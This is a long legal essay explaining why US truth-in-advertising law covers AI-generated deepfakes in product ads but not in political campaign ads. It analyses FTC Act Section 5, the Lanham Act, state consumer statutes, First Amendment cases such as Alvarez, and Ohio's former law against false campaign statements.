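# Why deceptive AI output in political speech escapes consumer protection law

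## What truth-in-advertising law covers and where its text stops

Consumer protection law in the United States forbids businesses to deceive people about what they sell. If a company lies about its product, a federal agency, state attorneys general, competitors or customers may take legal action against it. Political campaigns seldom face such action for lying about an opponent, even when they use artificial intelligence to create the lie.

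The problem arises most often with deepfakes and chatbot answers. A deepfake is video, audio or imagery made or altered with AI so that a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT, that answers users' questions in ordinary language.

In one hypothetical deepfake, a company that sells a blood-pressure pill runs an online ad in which a real cardiologist appears to praise the pill. In another, a campaign committee runs an online ad in which a rival candidate for Congress appears to praise an income tax increase. Neither the cardiologist nor the candidate said the words. The software and the intention could be the same in both cases, yet American law treats the pill video as a routine violation and mostly leaves the candidate video alone.

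The consumer statutes, as worded, don't cover the candidate video. The usual explanation is the First Amendment, which does protect a good deal of false political speech, but a court would normally consider the statutes' wording first.

### The test for deception

The central federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. It outlaws "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" and directs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to prevent them (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). Congress did not define "deceptive" in Section 5. The FTC defined it in the Policy Statement on Deception (1983), a letter to the chairman of a House committee. Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted, and a federal appeals court has cited it with approval (Fair, 2019).

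An advertisement is deceptive under the policy statement if it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning that it matters to their choice.

A representation can be express or implied, and the FTC judges it by the impression that the whole advertisement leaves, including pictures and sound. The pill video represents at least that the pill works and that this cardiologist recommends it. The recommendation is false even if the pill works. FactCheck.org's *False Ads* (2004) recalls that the FTC once made a toy company withdraw a commercial that used trick footage to show a ballerina doll standing and twirling with no hand holding it. The footage itself was the false claim, and it would have been just as false if a computer had generated it.

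The FTC generally does not challenge honest opinions, matters of taste or obvious puffery. But it generally treats experts' opinions as statements of fact, because people are entitled to rely on them, so the company probably could not defend the video by saying that the cardiologist only gives an opinion. The FTC also counts an objective claim as deceptive when the advertiser had no reasonable basis for making it. A company that never tested its pill is therefore advertising deceptively if it says the pill lowers blood pressure, even if the pill later turns out to do so.

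The law treats omissions similarly. A seller doesn't have to disclose everything a buyer would like to know, but it must disclose whatever keeps its other claims from being misleading. If the pill lowers blood pressure only in people who also give up salt, a video that omits this condition is deceptive.

The reasonable consumer standard protects advertisers from absurd readings of their claims. In a 1963 decision that the policy statement quotes, the Commission observed that a few people may believe all "Danish pastry" comes from Denmark, but that a baker does not deceive anyone by using the name. An advertisement can still be deceptive if most viewers see through it, provided that it misleads a significant minority of reasonable ones. When a seller targets a particular group, the Commission asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Its example is a cure marketed to the terminally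 ill, who may be unusually ready to believe an exaggerated promise. If the company shows the pill video to people who have been searching for help with hypertension, they are the relevant audience.

A caption disclosing that AI made the video might protect the company if viewers would see it and understand it. According to the Commission, however, fine print may not correct a misleading headline, and a pro forma disclaimer may not cure a deceptive message. In the Listerine case, the Commission held that a formal statement that the mouthwash gave no absolute protection did not undo the message that Listerine prevents colds.

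Materiality is the easiest element to establish for the pill video. The Commission presumes that express claims are material and treats claims that significantly involve health or safety as material too. It also infers materiality when evidence shows that the seller meant to convey an implied claim, reasoning that companies do not pay to make claims that don't affect sales. The video's fabricated cardiologist is evidence that the seller meant to convey such a claim.

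The FTC does not have to prove some things a layman might expect, such as intent. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant to liability for deception. Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026), in *Comments of Free Press*, point out that the FTC does not have to produce anyone the advertisement fooled, and Fair adds that it need not prove actual injury. The test requires only likelihood. A company's state of mind does matter when the Commission seeks civil penalties for breaking one of its rules. The U.S. Code then requires actual knowledge, or knowledge "fairly implied" by the circumstances, that the conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

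The candidate video meets much of the same test. It makes a false representation, that a named person favours higher taxes, which a reasonable viewer would probably believe. If the committee sent it to retired homeowners who worry about their tax bills, the rule about targeted groups would fit very well. The claim also matters to viewers, some of whom will vote differently because of it.

The FTC defines a material claim as one likely to affect a consumer's "conduct or decision with regard to a product or service". This extends slightly beyond the purchase itself (the Commission once brought a complaint over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter), but it always involves something for sale. A voter who turns against a candidate because of deceptive political speech is not making a decision about a product or service.

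The policy statement is weak support because it is a letter about how one agency intends to enforce one statute, and the agency could issue a different one. The statutes themselves set firmer limits, which depend on who brings the case.

### What the FTC can reach

The FTC can issue a complaint, hold a hearing at least thirty days later, and order the company to cease and desist. The company then has sixty days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Alternatively, the FTC can ask a federal trial court for an injunction. A company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty for each violation, and each day of continued disobedience can count as a separate violation. The figure in the statute is $10,000, but adjustments have raised it considerably, and LawNews.tv's *What you need to know when advertising your business* gives it as $46,517 a day.

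Settlements can cost far more. In 2002, the promoters of "Miss Cleo", a telephone psychic whose supposedly free readings left callers with enormous phone bills, agreed to pay $5 million and give up about $500 million in claims against their customers. *False Ads* contrasts this case with the impunity of political candidates.

AI companies are not exempt from any of this. Sayyed lists recent FTC cases against firms that oversold what their AI could do, including DoNotPay, whose chatbot was supposed to replace a human lawyer. Those cases concerned what companies promised about their products. It is much more contentious whether Section 5 also covers slant in a chatbot's answers, a question the FTC opened with a proposed policy statement in July 2026.

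The first statutory obstacle to applying the Act to the candidate video is the phrase "in or affecting commerce". Read on its own, the phrase is a weaker barrier than people tend to assume. The Act defines "commerce" mainly by geography, as commerce among the states or with foreign nations, and federal campaigns spend large sums on advertising that crosses state lines, so a determined lawyer could argue that a paid political advertisement affects commerce.

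The FTC does not read the phrase that way. In 2019 GBH, the Boston public broadcaster, asked Mary Engle, then the FTC's associate director for advertising practices, why truth-in-advertising laws do not apply to political advertisements. She said the agency can regulate only practices in commerce and added, "We don't have jurisdiction over activities that are fully protected by the First Amendment." GBH reported that those activities include political advertisements and the contents of books.

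This is an official's remark to a journalist, not a ruling, and it conflates the statute with the Constitution. But the Commission has taken a consistent position in its formal documents. The FTC (2016) limited an enforcement policy statement to "commercial speech the Commission has authority to regulate" in a footnote, which cited the factors it has used since a 1988 tobacco case to decide which speech is commercial.

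Some members of Congress seem to have shared that understanding. The Congressional Record Index's *Advertising* (1996) lists a House bill, H.R. 3995, that would have had the FTC impose monetary penalties for fraudulent political advertisements. The bill would have had little point if the FTC already had that power. FactCheck.org wrote in 2004, and again before the 2008 election, that no truth-in-advertising law governed federal candidates.

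The other statutory limit is on who can be a defendant. Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", except in certain industries with their own regulators, such as banks and airlines. The U.S. Code's *Federal Trade Commission Act* defines a "corporation" as a body organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members. This can include a trade association that works for its members' businesses, but ordinarily excludes party committees and advocacy groups with no business purpose.

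Campaigns escape the FTC mainly because of how it reads the word "commerce". The non-profit limit, which people sometimes cite, is a poor explanation. It might exempt a genuine charity that sold the pill for its own benefit, though nothing about that advertisement would be political. It also doesn't exempt everyone behind a political advertisement. The candidate who approves an attack advertisement is a "person", and the consulting firm that generates the video is usually a for-profit business. If Section 5 covered political falsehood, the FTC could easily find someone to name in a complaint.

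### What competitors can reach

Competitors can bring civil suits under a separate federal statute, the Lanham Act, which is best known as trademark law. Section 43(a) makes anyone liable who, "in commercial advertising or promotion", misrepresents the nature, characteristics or qualities of their own or another person's "goods, services, or commercial activities". A rival maker of blood-pressure pills that lost sales because of the fake cardiologist advertisement could sue for damages and ask a court to stop the advertisement.

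In 1988, Congress added the words "another person's" to the Act, extending it from lies that sellers tell about their own products to lies about someone else's. This change raised the question of political speech because, of all commercial advertising, an ad that disparages a competitor's product is most like a political attack ad, and a careless draft might have covered both.

Representative Robert Kastenmeier of Wisconsin, one of the law's sponsors, explicitly ruled that out. On 19 October 1988, when the Congressional Record's *House Debate on the Trademark Law Revision Act of 1988* (1988) shows him moving the bill, he explained that the section "specifically extends only to false and misleading speech" within the Supreme Court's category of commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale). On 13 April 1989, he told the House that the change "should not be read in any way to limit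 political speech". He said that political advertising and promotion, whether for a candidate or a point of view on an issue, were political speech and not covered by the term "commercial".

Courts often quote the 1989 remarks, but Congress had already passed the law by then. No member could have relied on those remarks when voting, and judges usually give a sponsor's later explanations less weight. The October 1988 statement doesn't have this problem, but it excludes political advertising only by implication. The two are consistent enough that it seems safe to conclude that the law excludes political advertising.

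The most useful reading of the phrase comes from a quarrel about physics journals. Two non-profit scientific societies had published surveys that ranked journals by price and by how often other researchers cited them, and their own journals came out near the top. A commercial publisher, whose journals came out near the bottom, sued. Judge Sand (1994), in *Gordon & Breach Science Publishers v. AIP*, concluded that "commercial advertising or promotion" has four requirements:

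- the statement is commercial speech;
- the defendant competes commercially with the plaintiff;
- the defendant's purpose is to influence consumers to buy its goods or services;
- the statement reaches enough of the relevant buyers to count as advertising or promotion in that industry.

In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement that the parties compete directly, but a plaintiff must still show harm to a commercial interest in reputation or sales. The pill video easily meets either version of the test. The candidate video meets only the requirement of a large enough audience. The two candidates do compete, and the video has harmed the reputation of the one it depicts, but neither is selling anything.

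Non-profit status makes no difference under this statute, which is another reason not to rely on it as an explanation. Sand cites a decision that applied the section to a non-profit pregnancy counselling group's fundraising letters because they promoted its services. In another case he describes, a non-profit association had reproduced fragments of an artist's work in a pamphlet against public funding of such art. The judge dismissed the artist's Lanham Act claim because the pamphlet was political.

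Ordinary buyers cannot use Section 43(a) either. A U.S. House committee backed a version of the 1988 bill that would have given consumers an explicit right to sue, but the enacted text does not include that right, and courts have allowed only commercial plaintiffs to sue under the section. A voter who believed the candidate video would have even less basis for a claim than a buyer.

One could object that a good deal of political advertising is commercial because it ends with a request for a donation.

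In *MasterCard International Incorporated v. Nader 2000 Primary Committee, Inc* (2004), federal judge Daniels ruled that a campaign advertisement does not become commercial speech by bringing in donations. Ralph Nader's presidential campaign had imitated MasterCard's "Priceless" commercials, listing prices for fundraising dinners and promises to special interests and presenting "finding out the truth" as something money can't buy. MasterCard sued, arguing that contributions had risen from $5,125 before the advertisement ran to $818,000 in the month it aired. Daniels found no proof that the advertisement had caused the increase. He also held that it would not matter if it had, because every candidate collects contributions and MasterCard's theory would make all campaign speech commercial. An Ohio court had reasoned similarly about a candidate whose website showed the governor as a quacking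 cartoon duck and included a link for donations.

These are trial-court decisions about trademarks, and MasterCard never accused Nader of lying about a credit card. They are good evidence of how judges read the word "commercial" but weaker evidence about the Lanham Act as a whole. MasterCard relied on an appeals court ruling against a political group that had used another group's name. Daniels did not dispute that ruling but distinguished it because it arose under a different section of the Act, which protects registered trademarks and has no exemption for non-commercial use. So the Lanham Act covers some political activity, but not a false account of what an opponent believes.

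### What states and buyers can reach

Every state has consumer protection laws that apply to advertisements running there, according to FTC guidance for businesses. State attorneys general are the main public enforcers of these laws. Many of the laws also let buyers sue, which Section 5 does not.

New York's version prohibits deception by anyone who is carrying on a "business, trade or commerce" or providing a service. To win, a plaintiff must show that a material deceptive act was directed at consumers and caused actual harm. Someone who paid for the pill because of the cardiologist has the basis for a claim.

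MasterCard also sued Nader under this statute, and the ruling on that claim is more relevant here because MasterCard alleged that the public had been deceived. Daniels dismissed the claim, writing that the campaign had not used the advertisement in connection with the sale or promotion of a product or service, or in the conduct of business, trade or commerce. The same reasoning would defeat a claim over the candidate video.

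Other states set a similar limit through their definition of a consumer. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, protects individuals who seek or acquire goods or services by purchase or lease for personal, family or household purposes, and voting for a candidate is not a purchase or lease. State laws vary widely, and some may define a consumer loosely enough for an attorney general to try applying them to a campaign, but they typically cover transactions.

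Truth-in-advertising law would cover the candidate video if a company selling tax-preparation software had made it to frighten viewers into buying the program before their taxes went up. The footage, the falsehood and the damage to the candidate would be the same, but the advertiser would be a business promoting a product with a false claim likely to affect sales. The FTC, a state attorney general and the company's customers could all bring a case.

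## Why the First Amendment treats political falsehood differently from false advertising

Congress could extend the consumer statutes to cover the candidate video with a short amendment that deletes "in or affecting commerce" from Section 5, treats a claim as material if it affects a vote, and lets the FTC pursue campaigns as it pursues pill companies. But a First Amendment challenge to the amended law would very probably succeed.

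A court would first ask whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on false statements about candidates is content-based because nobody can tell whether an advertisement breaks it without examining the message, whereas a ban on loudspeakers after midnight applies regardless of what is said. Courts presume that content-based laws are invalid, so the government must usually satisfy strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, by showing that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

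A viewpoint-based law treats one side of an argument worse than the other, and courts are even more hostile to such laws than to other content-based laws. For example, a law might ban false claims that a candidate will raise taxes but allow false claims about tax cuts. An amended Section 5 that applied equally to every party would avoid this problem, but it would still be content-based.

The existing Section 5 is content-based too, since the FTC has to consider what a pill advertisement claims before calling it deceptive. It survives First Amendment review because the Supreme Court treats commercial speech as a separate category.

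### Why the Court tolerates controls on false advertising

For more than thirty years after a 1942 Supreme Court case, purely commercial advertising had no constitutional protection. The case involved a man who handed out leaflets for submarine tours in New York. According to Freedom Forum's *Commercial Speech and Truth in Advertising*, he responded to a littering citation by adding a political protest to the back of the leaflet, but the justices still held that the leaflet was unprotected.

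The U.S. Supreme Court changed course in *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976). Virginia treated advertising prescription drug prices as unprofessional conduct for pharmacists. A woman who took medicine every day and two non-profit groups sued because they wanted to compare prices. In one part of the state, tetracycline cost from $1.20 to $9.00. Virginia argued that price competition would drive careful pharmacists out of business.

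Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, replied that the state could not protect people by keeping them ignorant of lawful prices. Even the message "I will sell you the X prescription drug at the Y price" deserved some constitutional protection. He thought a consumer could care more about such information than about the day's most urgent political debate.

Justice Potter Stewart saw that if advertisements are protected speech, every law against deceptive advertising is a content-based restriction on protected speech. Blackmun dealt with this problem mainly in a footnote, where he gave two reasons why the government could still police false advertising.

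His first reason was that an advertiser can usually check its claims more easily than a reporter or political commentator can, because it is describing its own product, which it presumably knows better than anyone. The second was that commercial speech is durable. Companies need advertising to make a profit, so proper regulation is unlikely to frighten them into giving it up.

Both reasons concern the chilling effect. When the government punishes false statements, cautious people also stop making true statements they might have trouble proving. The Court relied on this concern in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which bars a public official from recovering damages for a defamatory falsehood unless the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A pill company can test its pill before advertising it, and will keep advertising even if the FTC is strict, so the public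 loses little true information.

Blackmun added that the government might be allowed to require warnings and disclaimers in advertisements, and that the usual ban on prior restraints (orders forbidding speech in advance) might not apply. He put nearly all of this tentatively. But the footnote supports much of the FTC's daily work, and none of it applies automatically to campaigns.

Stewart went further in a concurrence that no other justice joined. He wrote in a footnote that material misrepresentations by one side could be grounds for setting aside a workers' vote on whether to have a union, but that such restrictions "would clearly violate First Amendment guarantees" in an election for public office. The footnote is not binding, but it is the most direct answer in these opinions to the idea of extending Section 5 to campaigns.

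Four years later, the justices set out a test for commercial speech in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). New York's utility regulator had banned advertising that promoted the use of electricity during the fuel shortage of 1973, and kept the ban after the shortage eased. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion asks four questions about such a restriction:

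1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of anything misleading? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it and the inquiry ends.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than the interest requires?

The advertising was truthful and New York's interest in saving energy was substantial, but the state's ban failed because it also covered advertising for electrical services that would not have increased net energy use.

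The last three questions are a form of intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review that laws often survive. A court never reaches them for the pill video, because Powell saw no constitutional objection to suppressing commercial messages that do not accurately inform the public. The government therefore does not have to prove that fake cardiologists are a serious national problem, that banning them would help, or that a gentler measure would fail. Under strict scrutiny, it would have to prove all three about false political advertisements.

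### Advertisements that mix products and politics

Advertisers have a reason to avoid the commercial label because commercial speech gets less First Amendment protection than political speech. A drug company might add a paragraph about health policy to a false advertisement and claim that the advertisement is protected as political speech.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products Corp.* (1983) largely prevents that manoeuvre. Youngs, which made Trojan condoms, wanted to mail unsolicited flyers and pamphlets to the public, but a federal law dating from 1873 prohibited it. The flyers were plainly commercial, but the pamphlets were harder to classify. One discussed venereal disease for eight pages and named the company only at the bottom of the last page.

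Justice Thurgood Marshall noted that Youngs conceded the pamphlets were advertisements, that they referred to a product, and that the company had an economic motive for sending them. He wrote that none of these facts was enough alone, but together they strongly supported calling the pamphlets commercial speech. He left open whether all commercial speech must have all three features. Youngs still won, because its information was truthful and the ban was too broad. But Marshall warned that advertisers should not be able to shield false product claims from regulation by mentioning public issues.

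The company selling tax-preparation software therefore could not defend its fake footage by pointing out that tax policy is a public issue. But *Bolger* also confirms that the First Amendment fully protects a company's direct comments on public issues. If the same company ran the footage without mentioning its software and urged people to vote against the candidate, a court would probably treat it as political speech. The company might still expect to profit if voters became anxious about taxes, but Marshall held that an economic motive alone does not make speech commercial.

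Political speech does not lose its First Amendment protection by asking for money. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Supreme Court called it settled that speech stays protected when someone pays to publish it, sells it for profit or uses it to solicit contributions. This constitutional rule parallels Judge Daniels's ruling that donations did not turn Nader's advertisement into commercial speech.

### How much protection a lie receives

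These decisions left open how the First Amendment treats a deliberate lie by someone who isn't selling anything. The U.S. Supreme Court took up that question in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

In 2007 Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a California water district board, falsely introduced himself at a public meeting as a retired marine who had received the Medal of Honor. The Stolen Valor Act of 2005 made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration, with up to a year in prison if the decoration was the Medal of Honor. Alvarez pleaded guilty but reserved his right to challenge the Act. Six Supreme Court justices agreed that it was unconstitutional, for two different sets of reasons.

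Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for four justices. The government had argued that false statements have no value and deserve protection only where punishing them would deter true speech. Kennedy answered that the Court generally allows content-based restrictions only in a few historic categories, including incitement, defamation, true threats and fraud, and that falsehood in general has never been one of them. Several earlier opinions had called false statements worthless, but those cases all involved some further legal harm, such as a damaged reputation or a swindle, and falsity had never been decisive on its own.

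Kennedy applied what he called exacting scrutiny, which SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, equates with strict scrutiny. He accepted that the government had a compelling interest in the integrity of its medals, but found that the government had not shown that lies like Alvarez's reduced public respect for them. A public database of recipients could also expose impostors without punishing speech.

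He also relied on counter-speech, the practice of answering false speech with true speech. People thought Alvarez was a phony even before the FBI investigated him. When the lie became public, strangers ridiculed him online and a fellow board member called for his resignation.

Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan cast the Supreme Court's other two votes against the Act. Breyer applied intermediate scrutiny, asking whether the Act's harm to speech was out of proportion to its benefits. He thought laws against false statements about philosophy, religion, history, the social sciences and similar subjects often call for strict scrutiny, but he saw less danger in regulating false statements about easily verifiable facts outside those subjects. The Act still failed his test because it covered boasts in bars and at home as well as lies that did real damage. He suggested that Congress could have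 written a narrower law, perhaps one that required proof of specific harm or at least materiality.

*The Right to Lie* (Dorf on Law, 2012) notes that Kennedy's four votes do not make a majority without Breyer's concurrence. When no opinion has five votes, lower courts generally follow the narrowest ground that supports the result, which here seems to be Breyer's. A commentator in the Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review (2012) called his concurrence controlling but regretted its narrowness. Courts that later reviewed state laws against campaign lies had to decide which of the two tests to use.

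For some political lies, the choice between Kennedy's and Breyer's approaches makes little difference. Kennedy would have applied strict scrutiny to a law punishing false predictions about what a rival's tax plan would cost the average family. Breyer very likely would have too, because the truth of such predictions depends on contested economics. But he might have applied intermediate scrutiny to a law confined to fabricated footage, because it is usually easy to verify whether a candidate spoke certain words on camera.

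That is an inference, since neither justice was thinking about deepfakes, and Breyer was especially wary of punishing political falsehoods. He wrote that a false statement in a campaign is more likely than most to change what people do, for example by winning votes, but that prosecuting it is also more dangerous because the prosecution could change the result of the election. He cited an example of a narrower law surviving in a political setting, the appeals court ruling that MasterCard had used against Nader, but declined to say whether the ruling was correct.

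The three dissenters offer supporters of an amended Section 5 little more. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, would have upheld the Stolen Valor Act because it punished only knowing lies about hard facts. He also stressed that the Act was viewpoint-neutral, since it applied whether a false claim flattered or disparaged the military. But he thought it "perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth" on history, science and other matters of public concern.

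All three opinions read the Act to cover only statements the speaker knew were false. Section 5 has no such limit. If it applied to politics, a candidate could be liable for an honest mistake about an opponent's voting record. *Sullivan* bars that liability even when the opponent sues for defamation.

Section 5 already requires materiality, one of the limits Justice Breyer found lacking in the Stolen Valor Act, and Congress could add a knowledge requirement. That addition would improve the law's chances of surviving a First Amendment challenge, but the law would then differ from ordinary consumer protection law by more than one deleted phrase.

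### When fully protected speech becomes fraud

Speech with full constitutional protection can still lead to liability for fraud. The clearest example is charitable fundraising, which the Supreme Court fully protects even though its purpose is to collect money.

Three times in the 1980s, the Supreme Court struck down limits on how much of a donation could go to fundraising costs. In the last of these cases, *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), it also struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of earlier gifts had reached charities. All of these rules applied to honest fundraisers as well as dishonest ones.

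Illinois's attorney general instead sued Telemarketing Associates, a company that raised money for Vietnam veterans, for fraud. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, the company kept 85 percent of the money while telling donors otherwise. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed the case because it read *Riley* and the earlier decisions as barring any claim based on the percentage a fundraiser keeps.

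In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates, Inc.* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously revived the suit, holding that a state may sue fundraisers who make false or misleading statements designed to deceive donors about the use of their money. The Court added, in a passage reprinted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Excerpts of the Supreme Court's Opinion on Nonprofit Telemarketing Fraud*, that merely failing to disclose the fundraiser's share is not fraud, though it can support a claim when intentionally misleading statements accompany it. The pill company has less freedom to leave out information, since an omission alone can violate Section 5.

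If the committee behind the candidate video used it to collect donations for a nonexistent taxpayers' legal fund, the First Amendment would not protect the fraud. But if the committee used the video only to win votes, it took no money from the people it deceived. In *Alvarez*, the Supreme Court plurality accepted that the government may restrict false claims made to commit fraud or to obtain money or other valuable consideration, such as a job offer. Congress rewrote the Stolen Valor Act along those lines in 2013, limiting the crime to lies told to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez*.

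Money may not be the right place to draw the line. Tushnet (2012), in *U.S. v. Alvarez*, pointed out that people also publish much noncommercial speech for material gain. Alito asked why a dollar given to a homeless man who falsely claims to be a decorated veteran should matter more than damage to the whole system of military honours.

These are fair objections, but the line has a practical advantage. A court can usually find out whether a donor gave $50 because of a lie. It would have much more trouble finding out why thousands of people voted as they did, especially when the ballot is secret.

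### Voters and buyers

Critics of the doctrine argue that it gives the least protection to the people who need it most. Someone who buys a useless pill can stop taking it, but if a lie decides an election, everyone lives with the winner for years, including those who never believed the lie. Mei (2026) concludes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that existing doctrine protects AI-generated political misinformation despite its harms, and warns that the First Amendment could lose its connection to the democratic self-government it is supposed to serve.

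A scholar, not the Court, reached that conclusion about the future of the First Amendment. Breyer accepted part of the premise, writing that political lies are more likely to affect behaviour, but he treated this as only half of the problem. Kennedy's plurality refused to weigh the social harms of speech against its benefits when deciding whether to protect it.

False advertising can do more harm than a political lie. A fake treatment for high blood pressure can kill someone, while most false campaign advertisements probably change few votes.

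Another criticism is that voters are no better equipped than buyers to detect a lie, and may be worse equipped. A person who takes a blood pressure pill can measure their own blood pressure and has a strong reason to. A voter has no comparable way to check a political claim, and has less reason to investigate it because a single vote almost never decides an election.

No justice in these cases adopted that argument, but none rejected it by claiming that voters are shrewder than shoppers. In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Supreme Court assumed that well-informed shoppers can judge their own interests. Blackmun's two reasons for allowing more regulation of advertising concerned the advertiser's knowledge and motives, so the audience's competence does little to explain why the law treats political falsehood differently.

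A better criticism is that Blackmun's reasons work well enough for ordinary political argument but don't fit the candidate video. A candidate who says that a rival's budget will close hospitals is relying on forecasts and on someone else's plans. But the committee that fabricated the video knows that the rival never spoke those words, and it is more certain of this than many companies are of their claims about their pills.

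The claim that commercial speech is hardier than political speech is also doubtful for well-funded campaigns. A campaign needs advertising to win as much as a company needs it to make a profit, and strict regulation would be unlikely to stop it from advertising. But political speech also comes from volunteers and people posting in their spare time, many of whom might stay silent rather than risk a letter from a federal agency. The cases described here do not settle how Blackmun's reasoning applies to deepfakes.

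Defenders of the distinction can point to the government's stake in elections. If the FTC could police campaign advertising, commissioners appointed by a president could accuse that president's challenger of deception a few weeks before the vote. The challenger might lose the election and then win the case months later. The commissioners would have much less reason to favor one blood-pressure pill over another.

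All nine justices in *Alvarez* signed an opinion expressing some version of the fear that the government would abuse a power to punish falsehood, although no majority opinion turned that fear into a legal rule. Kennedy invoked the Ministry of Truth from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Breyer imagined a government prosecuting a pacifist for posing as a war hero while ignoring similar lies by other political groups. Alito worried that a state able to punish false statements about history would use that power for political ends.

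The risk that officials would enforce the law with bias seems the best justification for treating political falsehood differently from false advertising, because it applies even if voters are unwise and political lies are harmful. This justification is weaker for fabricated footage, since an official has less room for bias in deciding whether a recording is genuine, but the official would still choose whom to pursue.

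The other main defence is that counter-speech works particularly well in politics, because the victim of a false political advertisement is usually another candidate with supporters, money and access to reporters. Kennedy's and Breyer's opinions in *Alvarez* both relied on counter-speech, so six justices accepted it in some form.

Their evidence that lies about medals get challenged was thin. Kennedy wrote that the government had not supported its claim that many go unchallenged. But Alito cited an investigation of 333 people whose *Who's Who* entries listed a top military award. Investigators could not substantiate a third of the claims. In a Library of Congress oral history project, 24 of the 49 people who said they had received the Medal of Honor had not. These lies lasted long enough to get into reference works and archives. A fake video that a campaign releases the night before an election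 can mislead voters even if it is exposed a day later.

Counter-speech is also available in commerce. A rival pill maker can advertise a reply, and in *Virginia Pharmacy* Justice Blackmun counted on careful pharmacists to promote their own services against cheaper competitors. Counter-speech is a reason for caution about any law against falsehood, but it does little to explain why the law should protect a lie about a candidate more than a lie about a pill.

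A law confined to one easily checked fact would avoid some of the danger of official bias. Breyer gave the example of a Michigan law against campaign material that falsely presented someone as the incumbent. A state court had upheld the law in 1986, and he took no position on the ruling.

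## Laws that forbid false campaign statements, and how they were enforced

Several American states once had laws that, much like an amended Section 5, banned false campaign statements and had an agency or a judge decide what was false. Courts struck down the laws in Ohio, Minnesota and Washington, but only after years of enforcement that left a record of who complained and what resulted. South Australia passed a similar law in 1985 and still enforces it.

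These records are the best evidence on whether laws against false campaign statements become partisan weapons. Ohio's law did, but its record mostly shows rival campaigns using a fairly balanced agency against each other, rather than the biased officials the justices in *Alvarez* feared.

### Ohio

Ohio made it a crime to spread a false statement about a candidate in campaign material if the statement was designed to help elect or defeat the candidate and the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A first offender faced up to six months in jail or a $5,000 fine. The committee behind the candidate video would have been easy to prosecute under this law.

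Complaints went to the Ohio Elections Commission, which had three Republican members, three Democrats and one independent. Anyone could file one. The Sixth Circuit's *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2016), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, describes three stages for a complaint filed shortly before an election:

1. A panel of commissioners held a hearing and announced whether there was probable cause to believe that the speaker had broken the law.
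2. If there was, the full commission held its own hearing and looked for clear and convincing evidence of a violation.
3. If the commission found a violation, it could refer the case to a prosecutor, who still had to win a conviction in court.

Probable cause is a low standard, well below "more likely than not". But voters rarely heard about the later stages before they voted, so a campaign could get most of what it wanted from the first stage.

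Ohio Attorney General Mike DeWine, whose office was defending the law, described the process in a separate brief to the Supreme Court (Ohio Attorney General, 2014). If a complaint was filed in the last 90 days before a general election, a panel had to meet within three days, or within seven if there was good cause for delay. The panel did not have to hear any evidence and could proceed without the accused. The commission had to alert the press, which often reported a finding of probable cause as a finding that the speaker had "lied".

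DeWine also gave figures for 2001 to 2010, covering the part of the election code that contained the ban on false statements about candidates:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Commission found a violation | 90 |
| Dismissed after a hearing | 48 |
| Complainant withdrew or stopped pursuing the case | 112 |
| Panel found no probable cause | 260 |

The commission found a violation in fewer than one in five of these cases. Complainants abandoned 112 others, typically after the election, which suggests that they wanted a headline before the vote more than a ruling on the truth. Some may instead have run out of money or interest.

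The timing of complaints also suggests this. Of 21 complaints about ballot-issue campaigns in 2010 and 2011, 16 seem to have reached a panel within a week of the election. Campaigns also advertise most heavily then, so some clustering would be expected even without any improper motive.

The brief contains much less evidence of bias among the commissioners. DeWine pointed out that they chose their chair on a partisan basis and that the chair chose the panels, which could make speakers from the other party suspicious. He didn't accuse any commissioner of favouring a party, and his figures don't show which parties won or lost.

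Speakers wrongly found to have broken the law had no timely way to clear their names. In one case, a panel found probable cause against a union less than two weeks before an election, and the full commission ruled four to three the day before the election that the union had violated the law. A state appeals court reversed the ruling about a year and a half later, partly because the union's reading of the disputed statement had a basis in fact. In another case, the courts took almost three years to clear a candidate's committee.

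The case that ended the law began in 2010, when Steven Driehaus, a Democratic congressman, complained that the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, had falsely accused him of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion". The group based the accusation on his vote for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Whether it was false depended on what counts as taxpayer funding, which was a large part of the national argument over the Act. A panel found probable cause anyway, and three of the group's officials received notice that they would have to testify. Driehaus lost the election and withdrew his complaint.

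The group had meanwhile sued to overturn the law. Lower courts threw the suit out as premature, but in June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that it could go ahead. The justices relied on DeWine's brief for their account of how campaigns used the complaint process. They did not decide whether the law was constitutional, as SCOTUSblog stressed. A federal trial judge struck the law down later that year, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed the ruling in 2016.

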